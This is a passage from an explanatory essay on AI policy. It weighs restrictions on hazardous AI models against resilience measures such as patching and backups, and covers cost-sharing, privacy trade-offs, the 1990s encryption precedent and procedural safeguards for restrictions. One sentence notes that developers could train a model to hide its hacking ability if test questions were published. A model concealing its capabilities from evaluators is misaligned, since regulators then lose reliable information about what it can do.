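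Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would earn $50 million by releasing a model, and that 5,000 hospitals would then each have to spend $40,000 on protection, or $200 million in total. The developer would have no financial reason to withhold the model, because it would pay none of that. If nobody else benefited from the model, withholding it would be better. But if honest users gained $300 million beyond what they paid, the release would do more good than harm. Making the developer pay the full $200 million would then stop a worthwhile release, unless the developer could raise its prices enough to cover the bill.

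The complaint is therefore a good argument for making developers contribute, but a weaker one for withholding the model from everyone. A government could tax AI companies and spend the money on hospitals' defences, though such a tax would be hard to collect from a foreign company that publishes its weights for free. Hospitals should arguably pay part of the cost, since a second login step also protects them from thieves who don't use AI. Some companies already contribute voluntarily, as OpenAI does with its $1 billion for people who defend essential services. But OpenAI chooses who benefits, and part of the contribution is cheaper access to its own products.

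Supporters of restrictions can also reasonably doubt that every institution that structural measures depend on will act. Patients bear the risk while hospitals improve their defences.

### Why governments neglect resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this criticism. To build resilience, the federal government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies, set up early-warning systems and quickly get information to the organisations that need it. They think it does these things badly because decades of added procedures have given too many people the power to block decisions, which makes unilateral action by the president look like the only way to get anything done.

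Restricting companies is also easier politically. The burden falls mainly on the businesses behind the technology, which they call "morally satisfying", and the executive can act without persuading Congress. Even measures that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. They still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, because a government that gets better at it will also cope better with the next dangerous technology. That is a sensible long-term aim, but it would do little to protect a water utility that might be attacked next month.

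At a Senate hearing on 19 November, for example, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that CISA had found a threat to water systems in July and briefed the states, and that the proposed cuts would hit the programmes that provide such warnings. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, would not commit to asking for more money. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* quotes his view that spending well matters more than spending more. He may be right, but organisations still need to receive warnings in order to act on them.

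### Who has to give up privacy

Restrictions and structural measures can both reduce privacy, and some measures of each kind don't reduce it at all.

| Measure | Who collects personal information | Whose information |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model from everyone | Nobody | Nobody's |
| Barring users by nationality | The developer | Every user's |
| Vetting and monitoring users | The developer | Applicants' identities and users' requests |
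| Identity checks on social media | The platform | Every account holder's |
| Monitoring by companies that host open models | The host | Every customer's |
| DNA screening | The supplier | Customers', with records kept for years |
| Faster patching and offline backups | Nobody | Nobody's |

Logs of requests to an AI model can be especially revealing, because people ask about their health, their legal problems and their employers' secrets. If a company keeps these logs to catch attackers, other attackers could steal them and governments could demand them. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid this risk, as the Stimson Center points out, but then the company has no record that might expose an attack.

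Withholding a model doesn't reduce users' privacy while only its developer has a copy. But Toner expects that people will be able to run equivalent models at home, and a government that wanted to ban those would have to find out what was on private computers. Patching software and keeping backups doesn't require this, so these are the measures that critics of surveillance have most reason to support.

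### The precedent of encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI with the US government's attempt to control encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. In the 1990s, officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

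Officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but its value to everyone else was much greater. The same may be true of a model that finds software flaws, because it can protect a bank as well as help a thief.

The precedent is weaker in other respects. Encryption mainly protects information, whereas an AI model can carry out much of an attack. A programmer could write encryption software alone, but building a frontier model takes a large company and enormous computing power, so a government can intervene before release as it never could with encryption. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a user later. Publishing the weights ends both kinds of control. Society could also tolerate criminals having secret messages, but not a pandemic. Encryption is therefore a better guide to policy on hacking models than on models that help people make biological weapons.

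Kapoor and Narayanan offer two other cases. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information on the internet. The final law applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. After terrorist bombings with dynamite, by contrast, the country accepted more government power in the form of wider FBI surveillance.

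Lawmakers narrowed the Feinstein bill by moving the burden from everyone who published the information to people who meant harm. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November 2026, has a similar focus. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate enforcement against foreign states, criminal organisations and others who misuse advanced AI. Prosecution places the burden on culprits, but it does little against attackers abroad and comes too late for the victims of a pathogen.

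### Safeguards that critics might accept

The objections from the Stimson Center and from Kapoor and Narayanan suggest what a procedure for restricting a model would need, though neither source sets out a full one.

Supporters of restriction would have to say in advance how far they would go. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether supporters would ban open weights, require approval for each new release or limit where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow as models improve if supporters don't answer. Congress could set limits on the restrictions in law, which would also address the complaint that the executive acts alone.

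The government could publish its grounds for restricting a model and its criteria for choosing trusted partners. It has a reason to keep the questions in its hacking test secret, since developers could use them to train a model to hide its ability, but much less reason to conceal who decides, how long a review lasts or what happens to a company that declines one.

A company facing a restriction would also need written reasons, enough detail to respond and a quick appeal to an independent reviewer. Anthropic says that in June it got 90 minutes and no details, though officials dispute its account. The executive order of 2 June wouldn't have helped, because it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. A reviewer with security clearance could have tested Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things. If officials feared an immediate attack, they could still act at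 once and justify the restriction within a few days.

Finally, a restriction could expire after a fixed period unless the government showed that it was still needed. This would suit Toner's adaptation buffer, and officials could be required to report what defenders had done with the time. An expiry date would also stop a ban from continuing once attackers could download an equivalent model.

Companies that restrict their own models could adopt some of these safeguards too. They could tell applicants why they were rejected, let them appeal, and publish how often their filters block legitimate work. That would help security researchers who can't get approval to test an exploit, though some explanations would have to stay vague so that attackers couldn't use them to get approved.

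These procedures would make mistakes easier to correct, but they would slow officials down, and delay could be disastrous if the danger was real. They would also not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong in principle to deny honest people a tool because of what others might do with it.
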